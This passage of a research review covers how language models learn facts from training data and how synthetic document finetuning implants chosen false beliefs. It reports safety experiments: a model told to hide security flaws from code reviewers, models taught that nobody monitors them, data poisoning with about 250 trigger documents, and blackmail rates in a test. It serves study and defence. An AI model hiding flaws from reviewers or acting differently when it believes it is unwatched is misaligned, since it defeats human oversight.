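Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested cause and effect by changing the training data of OLMo 2 models with one and seven billion parameters. They started from an early version of a model, changed some documents in the next stretch of training data, retrained on that stretch, and compared the result with a rerun on the original data. Even identical reruns gave somewhat different scores, so they repeated each condition three to five times.

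In one experiment, researchers chose facts that the model had learned during a particular stretch of training and replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always choosing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which was between 17% and 44% of all the documents.

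Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training, but the model may also have drawn on texts that mention only one of the two entities. If so, experiments that insert texts about invented things could overestimate how many mentions a model needs to learn a real fact, because invented things have no such supporting texts. A model trained on many documents about Tarn pumps may need fewer mentions of the Tarn 40's shut-off temperature than one whose training data did not include the name.

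Nadkarni and colleagues also tried to make models learn sooner. They chose exam-style questions that the original model got wrong at one point in training and right at the next, then moved relevant documents from the later stretch of training into the earlier one. They found these documents with either a keyword search or a search based on similarity of meaning. The table shows the models' accuracy at the earlier point. The scores in the first column are below the 25% expected from guessing because the researchers chose questions that the model got wrong.

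| Test and model size | Original documents | With documents from keyword search | With documents from meaning search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects), 1B | 21.3% | 29.1% | 22.0% |
| MMLU, 7B | 13.6% | 53.7% | 31.9% |
| OpenBookQA (science), 1B | 15.2% | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| OpenBookQA, 7B | 14.9% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| SciQ (science), 1B | 20.4% | 47.1% | 34.3% |
| SciQ, 7B | 11.9% | 59.4% | 49.6% |

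Adding relevant documents usually helped, and it helped the larger model more. But even in the best case, the model got about 40% of the questions wrong.

Nadkarni and colleagues had GPT-5 judge samples of the documents matched as relevant, and only 9.8% to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. GPT-5's judgements agreed only moderately with a human's, so these shares are approximate.

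They still give a rough idea of how large the overcounting might be. If the same shares applied to Christoph and colleagues' counts, only 11 to 67 of the 110 counted mentions that the Llama model needed to reach 50% would be real. That is close to the 10 to 100 exposures in Lu and Zhang's experiment, but the agreement may be a coincidence because the models and tests were different. Also, a sentence that names both entities is more likely to state a fact than a document picked by a search program is.

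These experiments establish that natural documents about a fact help a model learn it, which counting mentions alone cannot establish. They do not show how many documents a model needs to learn a fact, since Nadkarni and colleagues did not vary the number of mentions separately for each fact. They also cover only short stretches early in pretraining.

### Why two estimates can differ by a factor of 4,000

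Experiments with inserted texts control the number of exposures, but their results depend heavily on what the experimenter wants the model to do. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* used 2,048 invented facts, such as that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. One inserted text is a recommendation to add a little of the "celery-stalk derived spice" to soups and stews. Each fact had 200 to 300 different texts per language, each about 20 tokens long, for a total of some 5,000 tokens. The test had five multiple-choice questions per fact. When 360-million-parameter models were trained on English alone, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to about 96%. Most of the gain came within the first 300 exposures, and accuracy had nearly levelled off by 1,000.

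In synthetic document finetuning, a developer typically trains a model on about 20 million tokens to make it believe one claim and act accordingly. That is 4,000 times as much text. To see where the difference comes from, suppose the 20 million tokens are 40,000 documents of 500 tokens each, and each document counts as one exposure.

| What the model trains on | Tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the short texts about one fact, once | 5,000 | |
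| 1,000 exposures to short texts, including repeats | 20,000 | 4 times |
| 1,000 exposures to documents of 500 tokens | 500,000 | 25 times |
| 40,000 exposures to documents of 500 tokens | 20 million | 40 times |

A factor of 100 (4 × 25) comes from counting repeats and from document length. The number of exposures differs by a factor of only 40, or about 130 if 300 exposures are enough for the multiple-choice test.

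Even the factor of 40 does not mean that beliefs need 40 times as many exposures as facts. Recognising that Arqous comes from celery is much easier than acting on a claim in new situations. Arqous was also new to the model, whereas a claim taught through synthetic document finetuning may contradict what a model has already learned. Developers commonly use 20 million tokens, which may be far more than the minimum. Neither figure is therefore a general estimate of how much data a model needs to learn something.

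In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and its research partners found that a near-constant number of documents, about 250, produced a simple trigger behaviour at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. This result does not carry over to knowledge, because the documents all taught one crude association and any clear change in the model's output counted as success. To know a fact, a model has to give one particular answer instead of a plausible alternative, and do so for questions in many forms. The number of mentions needed to learn a fact also seems to fall as models grow, at least for rare facts. Anthropic cautions that the pattern it found may not hold for more complex behaviours.

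### Why older counts go out of date

Most of these counts come from small models, and training is changing quickly for the largest ones. In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If newer models also learn more from each exposure, counts from 2024 or 2025 are too high for them.

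Falling loss does not prove that models learn more from each exposure, because a developer can also lower the loss with a larger model or more training text. Lu and Zhang also found that loss is a poor guide to how quickly a model learns rare facts. The 4-bit models that needed 1.32 and 1.52 times as many exposures as the 16-bit models had losses only about 0.5% and 2% higher. The differences in loss can be this small because frequent facts dominate the average. In the experiment that used only biographies, the one ninth of people with the most exposures accounted for half of the tokens that state facts. A new model's data needs therefore have to be measured directly.

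### An experiment with a natural-text control

A defensible estimate requires giving the same model natural mentions and inserts about the same kind of facts, in the same numbers. A researcher could do this with an open collection of training data:

1. Choose several hundred real facts that each have a few hundred mentions. Have people check a sample of the mentions to make sure that they really state the facts.
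2. Remove every text that states one of these facts, but keep the other texts about the same people, places and products. A search for exact sentences would miss reworded mentions, so a language model should also look for them.
3. Assign each fact at random to a number of exposures, from 0 to 256, and to one of three kinds of text: the natural mentions in their full context, generated inserts, or the natural texts with only the fact taken out.
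4. Train models of several sizes from scratch, spreading the exposures evenly through training. Use realistic batch sizes and numerical precision, and repeat the runs with different random starts.
5. Ask the models to produce the facts and to use them, both immediately and after further training.

The natural texts without the fact show how much a model can work out from context alone. The researcher should also record the actual number of exposures for each fact. When *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* inserted texts at random with a target of 20 exposures, the actual number had a standard deviation of 5.

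Comparing the two learning curves then gives a way to convert inserts into natural mentions. Lu and Zhang compare 4-bit and 16-bit training with what they call an exposure multiplier, and the same calculation works here:

m = 2^(average of [log₂ n_natural − log₂ n_insert])

where n_natural and n_insert are the numbers of exposures at which the model reaches a given level of recall, and the average covers several levels. Suppose a model recalls 30% of the facts after 10 inserts or 20 natural mentions, 50% after 20 inserts or 60 mentions, and 70% after 40 inserts or 180 mentions. The ratios are 2, 3 and 4.5, and the multiplier is 3. If another experiment found that a model needed 50 inserts, the best estimate would then be about 150 natural mentions. In this example the ratio rises with the level of recall, so the researcher should report it for each level as well as the average. Counting the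 tokens in both kinds of text would also give a substitution rate for this particular goal.

The experiment takes little compute with small models. Each 360-million-parameter model in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* took about 24 GPU-hours to train, compared with 12,000 to 15,000 for a seven-billion-parameter model. A researcher could run all the conditions many times at the smaller size and then check the multiplier with a few larger runs. The main limitation would be that facts like the Tarn 40's shut-off temperature have too few natural mentions to serve as a control. Their multiplier would have to come from more widely discussed facts, and it might not be the same.

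## Can generated documents give a model chosen beliefs?

Developers use synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to make a model treat a chosen claim as true, whereas experimenters who count exposures want to know what ordinary training would teach it. The claim may be false, and the model may have learned the opposite from thousands of natural texts, in which case the generated documents have to outweigh that training. The model also has to apply the claim even when nobody asks about it.

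### How synthetic document finetuning works

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, described the procedure, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, refined it and tested the results more thoroughly. One of the claims in both studies is that cakes should bake at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. Teaching it to a model takes six steps:

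1. The developer writes a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It gives background, reasons and consequences, such as how the extra heat affects the crust.
2. The developer turns the description into a short list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a generator lists types of document that might mention it, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then plans specific documents of each type.
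4. The generator writes the documents, with the full description in its prompt every time.
5. The generator criticises each document and rewrites it, removing contradictions and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]".
6. The developer puts the same short tag at the start of every document, mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trains an instruction-tuned model to predict the text.

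The loss leaves out the tag, so the model never learns to produce it. The model learns that text about baking temperatures tends to follow the tag. A model trained without the tag and the web pages is more likely to bring up the claim when answering barely related questions.

Slocum and colleagues usually generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens for each claim and used them to train Llama 3.3 70B with low-rank finetuning. Generating the documents cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano. The description serves as the source document, and most of the generated texts are auxiliary views of it.

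Researchers use SDF to build models with known false beliefs for safety experiments, to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, and to set traps that expose misaligned models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used it in *Model Spec Midtraining* to teach a model about its own behavioural guidelines before alignment training.

### What counts as a belief

Wang and colleagues loosely define believing a fact as behaving consistently with it in a wide range of contexts. Their tests included multiple-choice and open questions. In the hardest test, the model received both the true and the false description and had to reason about which was more likely to be right.

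The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it really weakens with the square. The model then used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but chose the correct law when given both descriptions to compare.

Slocum and colleagues therefore measure what they call belief depth, which has three parts:

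- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in related tasks and reasoning that do not mention it.
- **Robustness:** whether the model keeps to the claim when it has to examine its own answer or when someone argues against it.
- **Internal representation:** whether the model's activations for the claim resemble its activations for facts it learned in ordinary training.

They tested 24 false claims of four kinds:

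| Kind of claim | Example | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of the event |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
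| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with prompting and direct weight editing. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before a conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes a stored association between two things, such as a cake and its baking temperature. AlphaEdit handles only single-sentence facts, so they had to break each description into many separate edits.

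### Does the model use the claim?

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues gave the models three kinds of task. For the cake claim, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on the claim only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the scores excluded ambiguous answers.

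Both prompting and SDF usually led models to use the claim, but much less often when the claim was egregiously false and the task was one of the practical ones. Direct weight editing mostly failed. It often changed one part of a story but not the rest, and making more edits per fact did not reliably help.

One invented theory was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. When Slocum and colleagues asked for improvements to a trading program, the SDF model cited the fictional researcher behind the theory and built the theory into its code. The edited model also used Fibonacci price levels, but only as the ordinary tool many traders already use.

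High scores on claims about events after the end of the training data are weaker evidence that SDF changed anything. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events, so the original model already tended to favour the false versions, in which these events did not happen.

Beliefs taught in English carried over fully to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, but in the experiments with invented facts, very little carried over between English and Arabic. The SDF model was ten times as large as the largest model in those experiments and was trained on far more text per claim. Either difference could explain why more carried over.

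Training can also change beliefs that should have stayed the same, as *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts* reports for a model with three billion parameters.

### Does the claim survive a challenge?

Prompting and SDF had similar effects on generality but very different effects on robustness. In one test, Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This reduced agreement with the false claim greatly in prompted models but only slightly in SDF models.

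For example, in 2022 Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. Slocum and colleagues taught models that it had passed by 52% to 48%. After the warning, the SDF model still reported that the amendment had passed, while the prompted model correctly reported that it had failed.

Two other tests had similar results. When asked to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, SDF models usually missed the false part, except for the least plausible claims. When Claude argued against the claim over four turns of conversation, SDF models usually defended it, while prompted models often gave it up. Direct weight editing also did poorly under pressure.

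Claims that contradict basic knowledge were much more fragile. The model that used the cubic law of gravity in physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason at length before answering. They tried four ways of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, but none consistently reduced its agreement with the claims. The model switched between accepting and rejecting a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Its developers may never have trained it to question its own knowledge, so this result may not hold for later models.

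Agreement with the false claim fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true description, a much larger effect than argument had. The original model was similarly easy to sway toward the falsehood with a search result that supported it. The fall therefore partly reflects how readily models accept documents in their prompts, and is weak evidence that the implanted belief was shallow. The fall is still a practical problem, because a model with web access could easily come across the truth.

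### Does the model represent the claim as true?

A model might learn to give answers that fit an implanted claim while its activations still mark the claim as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to pairs of statements, each containing an implanted claim and the fact it replaced. A claim passed only if the probe classified it as true and the real fact as false.

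Most claims passed this test after SDF, except the egregious ones. Most also passed after prompting, but prompted models often dropped the claim when challenged, so passing doesn't show that a belief will last.

Slocum and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which they included implanted claims in the probe's training data. They taught 20 false and 20 true claims to a single model with eight billion parameters and added 20 facts that they had not taught it. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every topic. If the model represents implanted falsehoods differently from true statements in some consistent way, this probe has a good chance of detecting it.

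The probe detected most of the false claims, but it missed every false event set after the training data ended and three of the five set before. Slocum and colleagues had also implanted true claims to stop the probe from simply detecting that a claim came from generated documents. When they left these out, the probe detected more of the earlier events but still missed all of the later ones.

The probe's success at detection does not prove that the model disbelieves what the generated documents say. The probe relied partly on internal features associated with hypothetical situations and with how ordinary a text seems. The generated documents also contained more words expressing surprise than web pages did. The probe may therefore have detected the generator's writing style, as a classifier for AI-written text might.

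### Which features of the documents matter?

Slocum and colleagues started with poor documents, which sometimes contradicted the description, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained obvious placeholders. They then had Claude revise the documents with a different goal each time. Making the documents more consistent with the description, or more direct in stating its content, substantially strengthened the belief. Making them more realistic helped much less.

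A correction by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They first reported that revising the documents greatly increased belief. In June 2025 they explained that a bug had left the description out of the prompt for the first drafts, making some of them inconsistent. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly, so its main effect had apparently been to repair those inconsistencies. Slocum and colleagues found that one round of revision helped but a second did not.

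The apparent credibility of the sources had little effect on the strength of the belief. Slocum and colleagues tested this by replacing the people and institutions in the documents with famous ones, replacing them with believable invented ones, or removing them. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but this changed much more of each text, so the cause is unclear.

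The original Llama model rated most of the documents as highly synthetic, yet training on them still changed its answers. Slocum and colleagues then added a notice to every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others, even when it listed exactly what was false.

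This makes some sense given how training works. Predicting "450" in a sentence about cakes lowers the loss whether or not the document opens with a notice that it is false. A model that can recognise a false document when asked may not apply that ability during training, or may learn the content anyway.

Slocum and colleagues always generated 40,000 documents but varied how many different prompts they used. At the lowest setting, all the documents were paraphrases of the description. Using more prompts hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it greatly improved the model's results on tests of indirect reasoning and practical use.

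That helps explain an earlier result by Wang and colleagues. A million tokens of paraphrased descriptions worked about as well as a million tokens of varied documents on the test that presents both descriptions, but in this test the model is questioned directly about the claim. O'Neill and colleagues found the same difference when they taught models facts about invented metals, where varied examples mainly improved the models' ability to use a fact.

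The format also had some effect. Documents worked better than plain explanatory text with the same number of tokens. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, provided the training loss included both the user's messages and the assistant's replies.

### What a shaping corpus needs from natural text

Wang and colleagues also compared generated documents with real ones. They collected news articles about events that happened after the model's training data ended, and generated documents about true events of the same kind. The articles were about twice as long on average, so the researchers matched the two sets by number of tokens. The generated documents taught the model about as well as the articles, and sometimes better.

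This is direct evidence that generated text can be as informative as human writing for this purpose. But the comparison may favour the generated documents, because Wang and colleagues normally derive their test questions from the same description that guides the generator, while journalists write without it. The questions also do not test what else the articles might have taught, such as how an event fits into a longer dispute.

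These experiments suggest that a corpus for shaping beliefs needs the variety of natural text, because a model can more easily use a claim that appears in many kinds of document. The corpus doesn't seem to need a human style, real authorities or a convincing appearance. It also works better without the disagreements and passing mentions that are common in natural text, so results from SDF are a poor guide to how much natural text would change a belief.

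### How much text does a belief take?

Many claims need fewer than the usual 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. The models typically began to agree with the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. With 10,000 documents, agreement on direct questions was already high for subtle falsehoods and for events before the end of the training data. More documents continued to help with egregious claims.

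Many of the documents can be repeats if the claim is plausible. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same but used fewer different documents, so the model saw each one more often. This did little harm for the more plausible claims. But for an egregious claim, that human reviewers always ignore code after a certain comment, the model's agreement with the claim on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 different documents to 50% with 2,000.

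A developer can partly predict how well SDF will work for a given claim. Before training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false answer when choosing between it and the true one. That probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. Asking the model to rate the claim's plausibility in words was less useful. So the amount of text needed to instil a belief depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

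Larger models have not been harder to convince so far. Slocum and colleagues tested models from several families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and found that belief stayed the same or strengthened with size. Wang and colleagues found that belief in egregious falsehoods was roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing ability. All of these models are now well behind the best available ones.

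### Training a model to believe its prompt

SDF needs a new training run for every claim or set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, and each document came after a prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. They wanted the model to treat any statement inside the tag as something it already knew, even if the statement had never appeared in training.

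The training data also included documents about true facts, so the model would not associate the tag with falsehood. The model also trained on ordinary instructions in which the tag was missing, empty or held an unrelated fact, which taught it to behave normally when the tag was irrelevant.

Sutradhar and Roger measured the belief rate, the share of answers that act on the fact without naming the prompt as its source, so an answer that begins "According to the facts provided" doesn't count. On simple questions about new facts, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The same generator wrote the training and test facts, which may have made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% after 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

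Adding facts helped more than adding documents about each fact. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, going from 100 to 500 documents per fact raised the belief rate only from 28% to 32%. This makes sense because the model is learning how to treat the tag rather than learning any particular fact.

For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger used SDF to train 25 separate models, each on 10,000 documents about one claim. The new method came close to SDF on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, except for events after the end of the training data. It did worse when the model was challenged. In one test, a user first asked whether the model was sure, then insisted that authoritative sources contradicted the claim. The SDF models were more likely to stick to the claim through both challenges.

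Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This helped when the model was challenged repeatedly, but SDF still did better. The added training also made the belief rate harder to interpret, because the model might only have learned to stop mentioning the tag.

The researchers also looked for evidence in the model's activations with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they most strongly promote. When a prompt to the original model contained a false statement, the lens showed words such as "false" and "wrong". In the newly trained model, these words were about as rare for false statements as for true ones.

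The method was less convincing in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, which had mostly learned to follow the tag. It acted on the supplied facts about 90% of the time, but at most about 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

### A belief or a well-learned role?

Training a model to accept whatever is in a tag raises the question of whether SDF teaches the model to believe a claim or only to play someone who believes it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that language models take on roles so readily that it is often hard to tell what a model believes, and that finetuned models pose much the same difficulty. They suggest that, in the worst case, there may be no definite answer for current models.

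A high score on open questions or multiple-choice questions does not show that a model believes a false description. The original model did well on both when Slocum and colleagues told it to pretend that such a description was true.

Other tests did distinguish the pretending model from the SDF model. The pretending model did poorly when it also had to examine its own reasoning. Slocum and colleagues also created situations where a wrong answer would cause real harm, so that playing along would conflict with the model's training to avoid harm. For subtle falsehoods and for events before the end of the training data, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model.

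They also trained a model to pretend. Its training conversations began with an instruction saying that the description was false but that the model had to act as if it were true. When they tested the model without the instruction, it did not believe the claim. If SDF only taught a role, one might expect a similar result. But a model trained with SDF keeps to the claim without any instruction, and a notice that the documents are false makes little difference unless the claim is egregious.

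The tests still cannot rule out that the model is playing a role it never drops. For plausible claims, such a role would be hard to distinguish from a belief, because the model uses the claim in new tasks, defends it and in some cases represents it much as it represents facts. It is much more doubtful that models believe egregious claims, since they often give up such claims when they examine them.

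The distinction matters more for some uses than others. Wang and colleagues instructed a model to hide security flaws in code, and used SDF to teach it that human reviewers ignore anything after a certain comment. The model sometimes added the comment, which could help reviewers find the flaws. Yet when it compared the true and false descriptions, it almost always recognised the claim as false. The method worked without a deep belief, and putting the claim in the prompt worked too.

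The distinction matters more for claims about the model's own situation, such as whether anyone is monitoring it. A researcher who teaches a model that nobody is watching wants to know how it would behave if unmonitored. If the model is only playing along, its behaviour may be weak evidence of this. Sutradhar and Roger therefore report only whether the model's behaviour changes, and do not claim that their method makes the model believe such facts.

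## What goes wrong when a model's knowledge is shaped with generated documents?

Even after a developer implants a claim in a model, the model may not use it where it matters, the claim may affect unrelated answers, and the training may damage other abilities. Several remedies for one of these problems make another worse.

### Knowing a claim without using it

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive and other unwanted behaviour, used SDF in 2026 to prepare models for its tests. The models often answered direct questions about the implanted information correctly, but their reasoning and actions in the tests did not change.

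The standard recipe is partly responsible. Its tag and web pages keep a model from bringing up the claim in irrelevant conversations, but they can also keep the model from bringing it up when it is relevant. Apollo therefore dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too.

Apollo also wrote documents closer to the situation in the test. If the test asks a model to rework server code written in TypeScript, a document saying that EU regulators prefer cautious programming may have no effect, while one saying that EU rules require a certain kind of error handling in TypeScript services links the claim directly to the task. Apollo got the best recall by putting the test's own prompts at the start of the training documents, but largely stopped doing this because it badly damaged some models' ability to act as chat assistants. A model trained this way may also use the claim only after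 those prompts, much as a small model could produce capitals only after the forms of request used in its training.

Apollo typically trained on about 9,600 documents, or 20.5 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues used about as many tokens, but in documents a quarter as long. Apollo also compared one pass over a larger set of documents with three, five or seven passes over smaller sets, keeping total tokens the same. In several experiments, three passes gave the best recall and the largest change in behaviour.

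This need not contradict the evidence that models use a claim more readily when it appears in varied documents, because three passes on that budget still leave about 3,200 different documents. The strongest evidence for variety comes from comparisons with much less varied text, such as a single biography per person or paraphrases of one description. Once a model has a few thousand different documents, repeating them may help more than adding new ones. Apollo gives no scores for this comparison, and some of its documents were tailored to the tests, which reduces the need for variety. A developer who cannot predict where the model will need the claim has more reason to generate new documents.

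The same gap can appear when documents teach conduct instead of facts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used SDF to teach Claude models about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. They were concerned that a model might recite the constitution without acting on it. Models that remembered more of it also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often in a test. But the models had trained on different amounts of text, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately. The models also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released.

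### The same names in every document

At one point, Apollo found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in its generated documents. This is the same kind of repetition as in the maths rewrites, nearly all of which began with "Problem:". In SDF, it could also teach the model something unintended, such as that Sarah Chen is an authority on every subject.

Apollo told the generator to avoid a list of names and phrases. It also put randomly generated names into the prompt, which worked well for this problem. Its researchers recommend reading about five documents and correcting the description and prompt until the results look right before generating thousands. A reader can't tell from five documents that a name will appear hundreds of thousands of times, so it makes sense to also count common names and phrases in the full set.

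A developer can also vary the instructions systematically. Sutradhar and Roger had a model propose 18 types of document for each fact. They combined these with six styles, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. That gives 1,296 combinations, but a generator could still use the same name in all of them.

### Damage to other abilities

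SDF usually trains a finished chat assistant on documents that contain no conversation. Apollo often saw answers that began normally but then ran on into random tokens or text resembling a web page, apparently because the models had become worse at producing the token that ends a reply. The problem affected between 2% and 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b but almost none from Kimi K2.5. Adding end tokens to the training documents was not enough to fix it.

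Some of Apollo's models also did worse on a test of following precise instructions and on a set of difficult exam questions. But Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss after SDF on three benchmarks of knowledge, science and maths. The models and training settings differed, so the reason for the different results is uncertain. Leaving out the web pages may have contributed to Apollo's losses, because replaying such text during training limits forgetting.

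Another remedy is to apply SDF before instruction tuning, so that the model learns to hold conversations afterwards. One team did this with Nemotron 3, a 120-billion-parameter model, and reports that the finished model acted on the implanted information and was as capable as a version without SDF. But this takes considerably more work and compute than low-rank finetuning of a finished model.

### Learning that spreads too far

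A new fact can also affect unrelated answers. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, call this priming. They used Gemini to write 1,320 short texts, a dataset they named Outlandish. Each text contains one of 12 keywords, all colours, places, jobs or foods. According to one text, people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion. A model trained on this text wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion".

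The priming score measures how much more likely the keyword has become after unrelated phrases on the same theme:

S = average of [P_after(keyword | phrase) / P_before(keyword | phrase)]

Suppose the probability of "vermilion" rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 after one phrase and from 0.0001 to 0.002 after another. The ratios are 100 and 20, so the score is 60, even though the word is still unlikely after both phrases. A high score therefore does not always mean frequent errors.

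Sun and colleagues trained models from three families on one text at a time. The best predictor of priming was how unlikely the keyword was in its sentence before training. Priming usually followed if the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand, and there was very little priming above that level. Three presentations of a text, 20 training steps apart, were enough to produce this pattern. Priming was much weaker across themes. For example, learning about vermilion had little effect on answers about countries.

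If the same pattern holds for SDF, the claims that conflict most with a model's knowledge will spread the most, because they contain the most surprising words. These claims also take the most documents to implant.

One of the two ways Sun and colleagues reduced priming was to rewrite a text so that intermediate words come before the surprising one. If the Tarn 40 manual says that the pump's warning light is mauve, a rewrite could first describe the light as pale purple. This lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in the PaLM-2 model and 50% in the Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM-2, it worked better than ordinary rewording or adding the logical consequences of the text.

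The other method was to discard the largest 8% of the weight changes and keep the rest. In PaLM-2, this cut priming by a median of 96%, and the model still learned the text. Sun and colleagues do not know why it works. They studied single texts, and both methods might work less well with thousands of documents that all repeat one claim.

SDF can also change a model's beliefs about unrelated topics. In one study, a researcher trained Llama 3 models on 40,000 to 80,000 documents about an egregiously false claim, then used probes to measure what the models represented as true. Training shifted the three-billion-parameter model's related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed unrelated ones. In the eight-billion-parameter model, unrelated beliefs mostly stayed the same, but related ones often did too.

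The same study concluded that training on false facts makes a model worse at separating truth from falsehood. Before training, the larger model rated obviously true statements 0.88 higher on average than obviously false ones. After training on false claims, the difference was between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two collections of ordinary conversations left the difference unchanged, but training on a collection of maths solutions reduced it to 0.75. Much of the decline may therefore come from training on an unfamiliar kind of text.

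Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including real minerals and rivers, famous fiction such as Hogwarts, and names they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model gave the made-up names an average probability of 0.8% of being real. After SDF on a single false fact, the average across 25 models was 34%. The models remained confident about real things and mostly still recognised famous fiction. SDF had evidently made them more likely to accept unfamiliar names as real, perhaps because the documents confidently describe things that do not exist.

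Sutradhar and Roger trained a model to accept facts from a tag in the prompt. Without the tag, it accepted false facts only 12% of the time. This rose to 56% when they left the ordinary instructions out of its training, and to 67% when they also doubled the learning rate.

Finetuning also leaves traces in a model's activations on text unrelated to the training documents. Researchers compared models before and after finetuning, including models finetuned on synthetic documents, and found a consistent difference in activations on the first few tokens of random text. When they added this difference to a finetuned model's activations during generation, the model produced text similar to its finetuning data. A model with an implanted belief may therefore be a poor stand-in for one that acquired the same belief in ordinary training.

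In other cases, the effects of SDF do not spread far enough. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) compared SDF with training on conversations that express liberal or conservative views. Training on the conversations had less effect on questions further from politics, but it still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias. SDF on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the model's sentiment on direct questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in practical tasks.

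Slocum and colleagues, however, found that SDF models usually did use implanted claims in practical tasks. The results may differ because only some claims determine an action on their own. A model can put an implanted baking temperature directly into an oven program, but a fact about factory farming does not determine what to do unless the model also cares about the animals.

### Can a model learn which documents to distrust?

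Generated documents are often easy to recognise, so a model might learn to give them less weight. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that ordinary training can teach a model something similar. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

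In the first stage, the model trained on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, while those with the other never did. For example, if xyz was defined as Cleopatra in a definition with the first string, the answers about xyz described a queen.

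In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, with no questions to show which were correct. It still learned more from definitions that began with the reliable string. The strings had no meaning of their own, so the model must have learned the difference between them in the first stage.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the first stage moves the weights to a point where learning a reliable-looking definition also improves answers to related questions. Measurements of the direction of the weight changes support this explanation, but it is incomplete. The effect was small, though it was larger in bigger models and with smaller batches. On one test, the model did even better with definitions that began with a string it had never seen, which the researchers cannot explain. They also caution that they used only toy datasets.

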